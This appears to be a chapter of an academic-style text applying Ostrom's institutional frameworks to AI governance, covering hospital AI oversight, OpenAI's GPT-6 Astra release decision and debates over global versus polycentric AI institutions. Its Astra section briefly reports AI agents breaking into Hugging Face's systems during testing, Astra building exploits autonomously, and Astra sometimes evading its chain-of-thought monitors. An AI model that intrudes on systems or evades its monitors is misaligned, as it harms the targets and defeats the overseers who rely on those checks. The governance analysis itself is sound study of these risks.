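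These conditions shape an action situation, the setting in which actors in given positions choose and jointly produce an outcome. One such situation arises each year when Törbel's families decide how many cows to send up the mountain. Together, their choices leave the pasture better or worse by the end of the summer. The villagers can judge that outcome by how much cheese they made, how fairly they shared it and whether the pasture will last. If they are unhappy, they can choose differently next year under the same rules or change the rules, so outcomes feed back into the conditions.

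Ostrom divided an action situation into seven parts: the participants, their positions, the actions open to them, the possible outcomes, each participant's control over the outcome, the information they have, and the costs and benefits. A different type of rule governs each part.

| Rule type | What it settles | Example from Törbel |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Cattle owner, herdsman, official |
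| Boundary | Who may take up a role or leave it | Existing villagers decide whom to admit |
| Choice | What someone in a role must, may or must not do | A citizen may send up only as many cows as he can feed in winter |
| Aggregation | How individual choices combine into a decision | Citizens vote on the statutes |
| Information | Who learns what | Herdsmen count the animals at the start of the season |
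| Payoff | What people gain or lose by their actions | An official fines anyone over the quota and keeps half the fine |
| Scope | Which outcomes people may bring about | A cap on the whole herd would be one, but the winter rule does the same work |

Choice rules, which limit actions, are easy to confuse with scope rules, which limit results. A speed limit is a choice rule for drivers, whereas a ceiling on a city's air pollution is a scope rule because it does not specify how people stay below it.

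In 1982, Larry Kiser and Elinor Ostrom distinguished three levels of choice. People make operational choices within the existing rules, as when a family sends eight cows up the mountain. They make collective choices about those rules, as when the citizens of Törbel vote on a statute. They make constitutional choices about who takes part in collective choices and by what procedure, as when the villagers founded their association in 1483.

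### The team around a doctor

In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) at the Alan Turing Institute used the seven rule types to work out how AI might disturb decisions in hospitals. Proposals for governing AI often call for a "human in the loop", a person who can step in before an automated system does harm. Morgan and colleagues looked at how doctors in England and Wales already oversee one another's decisions, then considered what an AI system would change.

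A hospital team ranges from doctors in training to consultants, who are the senior specialists, and legal liability depends on position. Courts compare a doctor's care with what a reasonable body of fellow practitioners would accept. The data specialists who could question an AI system have much lower status. A health service report that Morgan and colleagues cite found that few of them held senior posts and that hospitals had trouble keeping them, partly because they were on clerical pay scales.

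Examining the boundary rules revealed a danger that would take longer to appear. Doctors qualify and earn promotion by doing supervised work, so if AI takes over the tasks on which trainees learn, the next generation of consultants may be less able to notice when it goes wrong. The payoff rules add to the problem. A consultant who trains a junior doctor gains a more capable colleague, and the junior's career depends partly on the consultant's opinion, but clinicians may have weaker reasons to spend time checking and correcting software.

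Several specialists and the patient usually contribute to a treatment decision, but one named consultant is responsible for each admitted patient, so the aggregation rule gives people unequal weight. An AI recommendation may end the discussion too early, because people tend to defer to a machine's output. The information rules depend heavily on conversation. Senior doctors ask juniors how they reached a recommendation and how sure they are, which helps them judge whether to trust it. An AI system may instead give senior doctors more output than they have time to absorb.

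National treatment guidance supplies many of the scope rules. If a doctor rejects an AI recommendation and the patient comes to harm, it may be unclear who is liable. Choice rules are partly informal, because what a junior doctor may do alone depends on how much a particular consultant trusts them as well as on training and professional standards.

Morgan and colleagues concluded that "team in the loop" describes high-stakes oversight better than "human in the loop". Much of the oversight also comes from outside the team. The General Medical Council licenses doctors, the Royal Colleges set requirements for specialist training, and tribunals and courts deal with failures. In Vincent Ostrom's terms, clinical oversight is polycentric. If a hospital named one doctor as the human overseer of an AI system and changed nothing else, it would lose much of what makes the present arrangement work.

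Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their study is a sketch. They used one part of the IAD framework and drew mainly on published literature, without observing any teams. This is a serious limit for a study of rules-in-use, because doctors may follow unwritten rules. They also cite a survey in which 22% of UK public-sector professionals were actively using generative AI, while only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. Some of those users were presumably working out their own rules. The dangers they identify are therefore hypotheses to test through field research, which they also call for.

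### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

The same seven rule types can describe a decision at a frontier developer. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) described as an internal policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

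The resource here is the outside world's capacity to absorb risk, and the main question is how much of it Astra might use up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version without some of the browser's protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Given this mixed evidence, OpenAI chose the stricter classification.

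The community had been alarmed earlier that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra had no part in the break-in, but OpenAI was already tightening its controls when it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains most of the rules about who decides. Under the position rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the result. Under the boundary rules, the company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Outside experts can supply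 evidence if the group wants it, but they have no vote.

The aggregation rule is simple because leadership can decide without the advisory group. One person makes the final choice unless the board steps in. According to OpenAI's system card, the group made a recommendation on Astra, and leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

The choice rules show how a written rule can differ from a rule-in-use. The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced stricter controls and a pause on internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. Work that met them could continue, so the rule-in-use was to pause only the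 work that fell short. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the missing standard, so work within them was allowed. But the company was both writing the standard and judging its own compliance.

Even so, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

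Another choice rule concerns the weakest-link problem. If a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. *Path to Astra* does not invoke this clause. The clause limits how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but a careless developer could still lead a careful one to weaken its own.

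The main scope rule is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework sets no number for "sufficiently", so the rule permits a wide range of outcomes. OpenAI chose a restricted release. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a flaw is usable) with its normal safeguards, and 92% with the settings for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work, then extend that access through Daybreak Blue.

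The advisory group gets more information than the public. It receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The public gets a summary of the safeguards report, because the full version contains details that could help attackers. The summary does include unwelcome findings, such as a weakness in how OpenAI monitors Astra. OpenAI does this partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. Leadership judged the safeguards sufficient despite this weakness, but outsiders cannot check how much weight the decision-makers gave it.

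Payoff rules attach few consequences to a bad decision. The company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if an employee's report of a breach proves well founded, but the framework sets no penalty for a release that follows the procedure and ends badly. Caution, by contrast, uses resources immediately. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors in research. Users face clearer penalties than the decision-makers do, because OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban their accounts.

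The outcome began to feed back within six days of the release, when OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

### Who wrote the rules

Setting the two cases side by side shows how differently outsiders take part in them.

| Rule type | Who or what sets it for an NHS treatment decision | Who or what sets it for the release of Astra |
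|---|---|---|
| Position | Professional training grades, hospitals | OpenAI |
| Boundary | General Medical Council, Royal Colleges | OpenAI's leadership |
| Choice | Professional standards, court rulings, senior colleagues | OpenAI |
| Aggregation | Hospitals and team practice | OpenAI |
| Information | Team practice, audit procedures | OpenAI, with some disclosure duties under California and EU law |
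| Payoff | Disciplinary bodies, courts, senior colleagues | OpenAI and its customers, with legal penalties in the background |
| Scope | National guidance, budgets | OpenAI, with a general EU duty to reduce systemic risk |

OpenAI alone wrote the detailed rules on who decides, how they reach a decision and what they may decide. Outside law mainly affects what the company must publish and which risks it must address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company says it meets those legal duties. Its top tier for cyber risk uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own policy, but its definition of serious harm starts much lower than the policy's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under both documents, OpenAI still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

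The levels of choice also overlap. Leadership makes the operational decision to release a model, approves changes to the Preparedness Framework, which are collective choices, and picks the advisory group that reviews those changes. At the constitutional level, the board can reverse leadership's decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra might already have reached Critical, the company wrote that it would extend the framework to cover the new safeguards.

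Having the same people at several levels is not a fault in itself. Törbel's cattle owners graze the pasture and also vote on its rules, and every family there has a say in the rules and suffers if the grass fails. But in OpenAI's case, a few people hold the positions at all three levels, and most of the people a cyberattack could harm hold no position at any of them.

### Must, may and "or else"

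Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) proposed a way to show how binding a rule is, which listing rules by type does not do. It broke institutional statements into five components: who the statement applies to; whether that person must, may or must not act; the action; the conditions; and the "or else", a penalty for breaking it. Crawford and Ostrom called a statement with all five a rule, one without the "or else" a norm, and one that also lacks the "must", "may" or "must not" a shared strategy, which only describes what people usually do.

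Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. One of those duties is worth comparing with a similar pledge in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Component | Törbel's winter rule | A duty in Article 55 | OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any citizen | A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | OpenAI |
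| Must, may or must not | Must not | Must | Must not |
| Does what | Send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed in winter | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level | Deploy a model that has reached a capability threshold |
| When | Every grazing season | Whenever such risks may come from the model's development, market release or use | Until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
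| Or else | An official fines him | The European Commission may fine it, under a separate article | No penalty stated |

The EU duty is a rule, and the pledge is a norm. The "or else" can be in a different sentence or even a different article, but Crawford and Ostrom count it only if people agreed on the penalty through a collective choice and someone has the authority or duty to watch for breaches and impose it. The "corrective action" in OpenAI's framework might meet this test for an employee who ignores the policy, but not for the company as a whole, because the framework gives no outside body the authority to penalise OpenAI. The board can reverse a release, but that corrects the decision without penalising anyone.

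In other respects the pledge is more demanding than the EU duty. It names a specific action, deployment, and a condition that must be met first. The EU duty covers many more situations but does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Adding an "or else" to a vague duty may change behaviour less than adding one to a precise duty, because a provider can dispute whether it broke the vague one.

A law can also add an "or else" to a company's pledge later. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The company has designated this document as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, under which large developers must follow the framework they publish or face a civil penalty. Much the same promise is therefore a norm in one OpenAI document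 and a rule in another, although the company wrote both.

Crawford and Ostrom accounted for the force of norms by adding terms to a game's payoffs for the pride or good reputation that people gain by following a norm, and for the guilt or criticism they suffer when they break it. Suppose that one of the five developers gains 6 by skipping a safety test, as it does when *d* is 4, but loses 2 in reputation for breaking a public pledge to test. It still gains 4 overall, so a law with a one-in-five chance of catching it would need a fine of more than 20 to outweigh that gain. If it lost 7 in reputation, the pledge would be enough without a fine.

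### Why the framework cannot predict

In Ostrom's terms, a framework is a list of things to look at, a theory adds assumptions about which of them matter and why, and a model makes those assumptions precise enough to derive a result. LaCroix and Mohseni's simulation of 100 researchers is a model, so it can imply that small groups cooperate more easily, and it can turn out to be wrong. The IAD framework doesn't imply any particular result, so it can't be wrong in that way.

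In the Astra case, the seven sets of rules fit at least two theories of why OpenAI's leaders delayed parts of the work. They may have feared that the model would cause a disaster, or they may have been responding to the attention that the Hugging Face incident had drawn to the company. If a later model were equally dangerous but arrived when the company was getting little attention, just as a competitor was about to release its own model, OpenAI would delay again under the first theory but would probably delay less under the second.

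Two careful analysts may also fill in the framework differently. One could treat the requirement to minimise severe harm as a scope rule that limits the results of a release, and the other could equally treat it as a choice rule that forbids leadership to approve a release without adequate safeguards. Published documents are also a weak guide to rules-in-use. Interviews or internal records could establish how often OpenAI's leaders follow the Safety Advisory Group, but the release documents cannot. If leaders always follow the group, it in effect decides, whatever the written procedure is, but it matters much less if they often overrule it.

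Prediction would require many cases. Researchers could code dozens of releases at several companies, record which ones were delayed or restricted, and test whether particular rules affected those decisions. They might find, for instance, that companies delay more often when a board can overrule the chief executive. Cox and colleagues could test Ostrom's design principles this way because they had 77 cases, including failures. When OpenAI released Astra, it had put only one model at the Critical level, and one case is too few to separate the effect of its rules from the effect of that summer's events.

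## One global authority or many: the scholarship since 2019

OpenAI wrote most of the rules under which it released Astra. Outsiders who want a larger part in writing such rules can work through one global body or many separate ones. The debate about this choice draws heavily on an older one about climate change, in which Elinor Ostrom defended the use of many centres of authority.

### Ostrom on climate change

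Several policy analysts, among them the economist William Nordhaus, had argued that reducing the threat of climate change requires an enforceable global treaty. Their reasoning, which resembles Hardin's, is that nobody will pay to cut their own emissions unless an outside authority makes them. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, gave two reasons to doubt this. Researchers had found a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperated without being forced to. Cutting emissions also has local benefits. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air, whatever other countries do.

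The mayors of 1,026 American cities had already pledged to cut emissions by at least 5% from 1990 levels. Ten eastern states were auctioning emission permits to power producers, and the European Union ran a trading scheme for about 12,000 large industrial plants. Ostrom valued the differences between such schemes because people in one place could see what worked in another. She also pointed out that the same cities, states and firms would have to carry out any treaty.

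Ostrom admitted that these efforts had not yet produced a major fall in global emissions. Her European evidence was also thin. She credited the trading scheme with substantial reductions and cited a 2% fall in carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005, but the scheme only opened in 2005.

Ostrom named five dangers of acting through many centres:

- Leakage: a factory may move to a country with weaker rules and go on polluting there.
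- Inconsistent policies: a firm with a cleaner technology may be able to sell it only where the local rules suit it.
- Inadequate certification: one study looked at 93 randomly chosen projects that earned carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol, and found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge.
- Gaming: refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas, HFC-23, as from selling refrigerants. Some appear to have made the gas in order to destroy it.
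- Free riding: many governments and firms were increasing their emissions and had no policy to reduce them.

Ostrom supported a treaty, which she called a "vital, but missing step", and objected only to waiting for one. She expected some of the five dangers to persist under a treaty. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, a paper for the World Bank the year before, she had argued that free riding also weakens the case for relying on a single governmental unit. Every country gains if others negotiate and enforce an agreement, so states face the same free-riding problem when they try to build the authority meant to solve it.

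Her argument applies only partly to AI. Emissions add up, so a country that cuts its own helps a little even if its neighbour does nothing. Where the outcome depends on the least careful developer, partial participation may achieve much less. Leakage could also be faster, because a developer may be able to rent computing power abroad much sooner than a steel company could build a mill there. But her point about delay is stronger for AI, because AI changes faster than the climate does.

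In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) applied polycentric theory directly to AI. Shackelford is a member of the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University. He and Dockery saw state, national and international regulators preparing rules with little sense of how these could reinforce one another. They used the theory to look for ways to nest these layers of regulation, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China. This nesting resembles the last of Ostrom's eight design principles.

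They paid special attention to self-driving cars, which suit the theory well because most crashes caused by one state's lax rules would happen in that state. Success with cars would therefore be weak evidence that the same approach works for frontier AI.

### Six considerations from the history of treaties

In 2019, Luke Kemp, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and several colleagues proposed specialised central agencies for AI to a United Nations panel. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) were more sceptical of the idea. They used the history of other international regimes to identify the costs and benefits of putting an issue under one institution. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. States govern trade mostly through the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, but govern the environment through hundreds of separate agreements.

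There are two arguments for a central body. First, it has more power over states and other organisations. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Second, without a central body, two treaties can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to reduce such gases. Governments resolved the conflict only by amending the protocol at Kigali, almost three decades after signing it, and the amendment takes a long time to phase in.

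A central body is also cheaper to take part in. When every issue has its own forum, countries and civil society groups have to pay for travel and reports for each one, and the poorest drop out first. In AI, each forum must also hire machine learning experts, who are scarce.

Slowness and brittleness are arguments against a central body. States took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more about the technology than governments do.

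The trade figures are weaker evidence against centralisation than they appear, because the later round had more than six times as many parties and covered much more than tariffs. The Uruguay Round also created the WTO, the strongest example in favour of a central body. Its history suggests that a powerful institution may take seven or eight years to negotiate, which is a serious delay for AI but does not make the institution a mistake.

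Cihon and colleagues used "brittleness" to mean that a central body may fail to adapt and may do great damage when it fails. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. Lobbyists also need to win over only one institution. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization faced accusations of undue corporate influence. A body that survives but achieves nothing may be worse than one that collapses, because governments can cite it as a reason not to try anything else. Many separate bodies would all have to fail at once to cause a similar breakdown. Having many forums does not prevent capture, though, because rich companies can send people to all of them, which small charities can't do.

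The trade-off between broad membership and strict rules also counts against a central body. To let the United States join the 2015 Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, negotiators settled for national pledges with few legal obligations. This weakened the agreement for every country, and the United States later left anyway. Smaller agreements can be easier for a reluctant power to accept. Some researchers credit a US-led partnership in Asia and the Pacific with winning nonbinding climate commitments from countries outside the Kyoto Protocol's limits.

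The last two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, can favour either one authority or many. Forum shopping means choosing the venue most likely to give you the result you want. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property in trade from one United Nations body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed venues when talks stalled, and they won a treaty banning the weapons. Policy coordination is easier within a single body, but separate bodies can sometimes coordinate too. Many trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

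Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they advised watching whether the existing bodies organised themselves. They also warned that the real obstacle might be rivalry between states, which a new institution would not remove. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had the express support of the United States, and their power may have come partly from that support.

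Their method can identify what might go wrong but not how often it does, because each consideration rests on a few examples chosen to illustrate it. Nobody has a set of global technology regimes to match the local cases that Cox and colleagues compared, and there may never have been enough such regimes to compile one.

### An atomic agency for AI

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, soon supported the idea. The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

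The proposal directly addresses the problem of the five developers who could each skip a safety test. A body that could inspect and penalise every developer would give each of them a reason to test without having to trust the others. If it covered every country, a careless developer could not escape it by moving. None of Ostrom's early movers on climate had this reach, since a city can cut its own emissions but has no power over a factory on another continent.

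Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the search for a single institution as having faded. Carnegie compared proposed AI bodies with existing ones in other fields and expected a regime complex to emerge, for three reasons. AI governance involves several jobs, such as assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and preventing conflict. Some of these jobs require every country to take part, while others may work only among a few that agree. States can also begin with voluntary commitments when they cannot agree on a treaty.

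The Carnegie Endowment acknowledged that such an arrangement could leave gaps and let rival powers create competing bodies. It recommended agreeing on shared principles early and including China in some of the talks. It also questioned how far the nuclear precedent applies. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries that wanted civilian nuclear technology had no other supplier, so they had to accept strict conditions. If the United States attached strict conditions to advanced AI today, other countries might turn to China.

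One of its examples, the Financial Action Task Force, falls between a treaty and a loose patchwork. The G7, a group of large market democracies, set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force, which has no treaty behind it, publishes standards and lists the countries that fall short. The penalty comes from thousands of private banks, which tend to reduce their business with the listed countries. The IMF and the UN Security Council later accepted the standards.

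The Carnegie Endowment suggested that a similar body could rate countries on their AI rules, so that companies would avoid the lowest-rated countries. This could discourage developers from moving to countries with weak rules, but it would do less about developers already in the countries running the scheme. A G7 body would have to be willing to give the United States a bad rating, and investors would have to act on it.

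Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, compared creating new central institutions with improving coordination among existing ones. They asked whether each option would help states coordinate and whether its decisions would be democratic, in principle and under present conditions. They distinguished two kinds of obstacle. The first is that states compete over AI and have no government above them to enforce an agreement. The second is that international institutions are often slow or overloaded, or have mandates with unclear limits.

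In their view, these obstacles make an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unworkable. Such an agency would need unprecedented powers to cover everything from biased software to advanced models. The IAEA began in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Wide agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons helped, and no such agreement exists on AI. AI also doesn't face the same physical bottlenecks as nuclear material, which an agency can count and guard.

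The last objection, that one body cannot govern all of AI, is much weaker for frontier models. Roberts and colleagues themselves observe that the capacity to develop AI is highly concentrated, and that the United States restricts chip exports to slow China's progress. Cihon and colleagues also note that few suppliers control most computing power. An agency could not inspect every program that sorts job applications, but it might be able to inspect the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model.

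Roberts and colleagues called the present arrangement a weak regime complex because its members mostly work separately. They proposed strengthening it with shared goals, better exchange of information and ways to settle conflicts. They suggested the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that had already written AI principles, as a temporary source of expert advice. A broader group such as the G20 could delegate specific projects to the OECD, which might make the results more acceptable to countries outside it.

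Their main precedent is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when attention shifted from a central agreement to action by cities, companies and governments. They cite research finding that the boldest climate pledges were also the most credible. But even credible pledges can be insufficient. They also concede that states compete more fiercely over AI than over climate.

### Who uses Ostrom's theory

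Several of these works use the word "polycentric", but in different senses. Shackelford and Dockery set out to apply Elinor Ostrom's line of research. Cihon and colleagues cite her climate article for the idea that many centres can experiment and learn, which they treat as one argument among several. Roberts and colleagues don't cite her. They call the AI regime complex polycentric but criticise its members for working in isolation. Such bodies may be independent centres that hardly form a system by Vincent Ostrom's definition. Roberts and colleagues recommend a stronger arrangement, closer to what he meant, in which the bodies align their goals and settle their conflicts.

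Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) use "polycentric" differently in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that lawmakers keep treating AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform, and so write contradictory rules. They propose treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and trace how five kinds of power move among the four. Their polycentric design draws on the separation of powers and federalism, in which institutions check one another.

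This conceptual proposal fits awkwardly with the Ostroms' definition, because an AI system is not formally independent of the company that owns it and can switch it off. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say they are describing what such systems do in society, without claiming that the systems are persons. They also limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, which leaves open how a global arrangement could include China.

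The design principles themselves play a central part in Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*. Harré studies organisations that use AI systems as semi-autonomous agents. He treats Ostrom's principles as rules that change the payoffs of the people and programs inside an organisation, and combines them with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation splits a change in average performance into two parts:

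average fitness × change in average performance = selection between groups + selection within groups

Each part measures how closely success goes together with performance. The first part is positive if cooperative firms grow faster than others, and the second is negative if selfish employees or programs get ahead inside each firm. Suppose the first part is 3 and the second is −5. The total is −2, so cooperation declines. If graduated sanctions made selfishness less profitable and raised the second part to −1, the total would become 2 and cooperation would spread.

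Harré therefore uses Ostrom's theory more than most writers on global governance do, but he applies it mainly to organisations that deploy AI. The equation also implies that, on a global scale, selection between groups would work only if careless groups lost ground to careful ones before doing lasting harm to everybody.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Ostrom's case for experiments also depends on companies reporting their near misses and on others acting on the reports. If an AI system caused an irreversible disaster, the lesson would come too late, so people would have to learn from near misses, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in.

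The argument that many bodies would all have to fail at once also holds only when any one of them can prevent the harm. Suppose instead that ten countries each oversee their own developers, and that each has a 95% chance of preventing a disaster. The chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. A single global body with a 90% chance of success would do better, even though it is less reliable than any of the ten.

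If three bodies independently check the same model, and each has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. Multiple authorities therefore offer much more protection when several of them oversee each developer than when they divide the developers among themselves. This protection depends on the checks being independent, because three regulators who rely on the same company's test results are likely to miss the same flaw.

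The time needed to set up a global body also matters. Suppose that the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is 2% if nobody governs AI and 1% if many centres each do what they can. A good global body would cut the risk to 0.2%, but would take eight years to set up, a little longer than the Uruguay Round. A bad one would take just as long and would displace the other centres without replacing their work, so the risk would return to 2%. These invented figures illustrate how the arguments interact over 20 years.

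| Course of action | Yearly risk, years 1–8 | Yearly risk, years 9–20 | Chance of disaster within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until a good global body is ready | 2% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Rely on many centres throughout | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Use many centres, then add a good global body | 1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Use many centres, then replace them with a bad global body | 1% | 2% | 28% |

Waiting for a good global body is almost as bad as never having one, which supports Ostrom's objection to delay. The best result comes from acting through many centres now and adding the global body later, as she recommended for climate. The last row shows the outcome Cihon and colleagues feared. With these numbers, states should found the global body only if they think it has at least a 53% chance of being good.

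That figure depends on how the institution is designed. Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, under which an institution expires unless its members renew it. If states could close a bad body after five years and let the many centres resume their work, the required chance of success would fall to about 33%. If a bad body achieved nothing but left the other centres alone, it would add no risk in this example, so even a small chance of success would justify trying.

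The required chance that a global body would be good depends even more on how well the many centres perform. If some countries with capable developers take no part, the centres might reduce the yearly risk of disaster only from 2% to 1.8%. Relying on them for 20 years would then carry about a 30% chance of disaster. A global body would be worth founding with only a 10% chance of being good, because a bad one would displace centres that were providing little protection. The case for a central authority is therefore strongest when the existing centres reduce risk least.

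The case is also stronger for a narrow body than for a broad one. Cihon and colleagues noted that a central institution could govern only part of AI, such as large-scale computing resources. Such a body would have fewer issues to negotiate, and if it turned out badly, hospitals, cities and national regulators could carry on with the rest of their work.

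## Whether today's governing bodies adjust to one another

How much the existing centres of authority reduce risk depends on whether they take account of one another, as well as on how many there are. Ten regulators who ignore one another may all do the easy work and leave the hard work undone. They would be a patchwork rather than a polycentric system in Vincent Ostrom's sense, which requires mutual adjustment.

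### What a working system needs

*Polycentric Systems of Governance* (Carlisle and Gruby, 2019) presents a model of what helps a polycentric system govern natural resources well. Carlisle's doctoral dissertation, *Governing Complexity* (2018), sets out the model in detail. The model begins with two defining attributes: the decision-making centres overlap and have some autonomy, and they choose to take account of one another. It then adds seven enabling conditions that may help a system adapt to change, write rules that fit the problem, and survive the failure of any one centre.

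| Enabling condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Centres use different rules | If they all copy one policy, they learn nothing by comparing results and may all fail together |
| Centres work at several levels and across borders | Local bodies know local conditions but often lack authority over problems that cross a border |
| Their combined authority covers the whole problem | Pasadena cannot clear its smog if many of the causes lie outside the city |
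| General rules bind every centre | They limit what each centre may do and let new centres enter |
| Centres meet and learn from one another | Otherwise each has to repeat the others' mistakes |
| People can hold each centre to account | Otherwise officials who share a duty can leave it to somebody else |
| Centres have formal and informal ways to settle conflicts | Courts can be slow and expensive, and appeals to higher authorities tend to centralise power |

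Carlisle cites cases of systems with many centres working badly. In China's Pearl River basin, governing bodies competed so hard for resources that they became less effective and less able to adapt. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, several bodies shared responsibility for controlling infectious diseases, so citizens did not know whom to blame and officials had a reason to shirk. Powerful participants can also capture the forums where the centres meet. Carlisle's own fieldwork was in Palau, where local, national and global bodies all helped govern a reef fishery. The fish had still been dwindling, and many people believed the decline had lasted decades.

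A later review article, *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, also reports both good and bad outcomes. Carlisle calls the model an ideal type and does not claim that it suits anything besides natural resources. For AI, the seven conditions are therefore a checklist, and there is no evidence yet that meeting them leads to safer models.

### The centres in late 2026

| Centre | What it does | Its hold over a frontier developer |
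|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Oversees the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Legal duties, which the European Commission can back with fines |
| US federal bodies | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with developers, while Congress debates a frontier law | Mostly voluntary |
| US states | California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents; Illinois adds outside audits | Legal duties |
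| China's government | Requires companies to register many public AI services | Legal duties inside China |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Forty experts assess the evidence, and governments discuss it at a yearly meeting | None |
| OECD | Publishes principles and definitions, and collects voluntary reports from companies | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests | None, and it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model |
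| Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Write technical standards | Only where a law or a customer requires the standard |
| US–China dialogue | Lets the two governments discuss risks and incidents | None |

Governments and the EU hold nearly all the binding power, and the international bodies mostly supply evidence, definitions and a place to talk. The United States and China can each regulate the developers on their own territory, which covers most frontier developers. But none of the bodies in the table can make both governments use that authority, and neither government is accountable to people its developers harm abroad.

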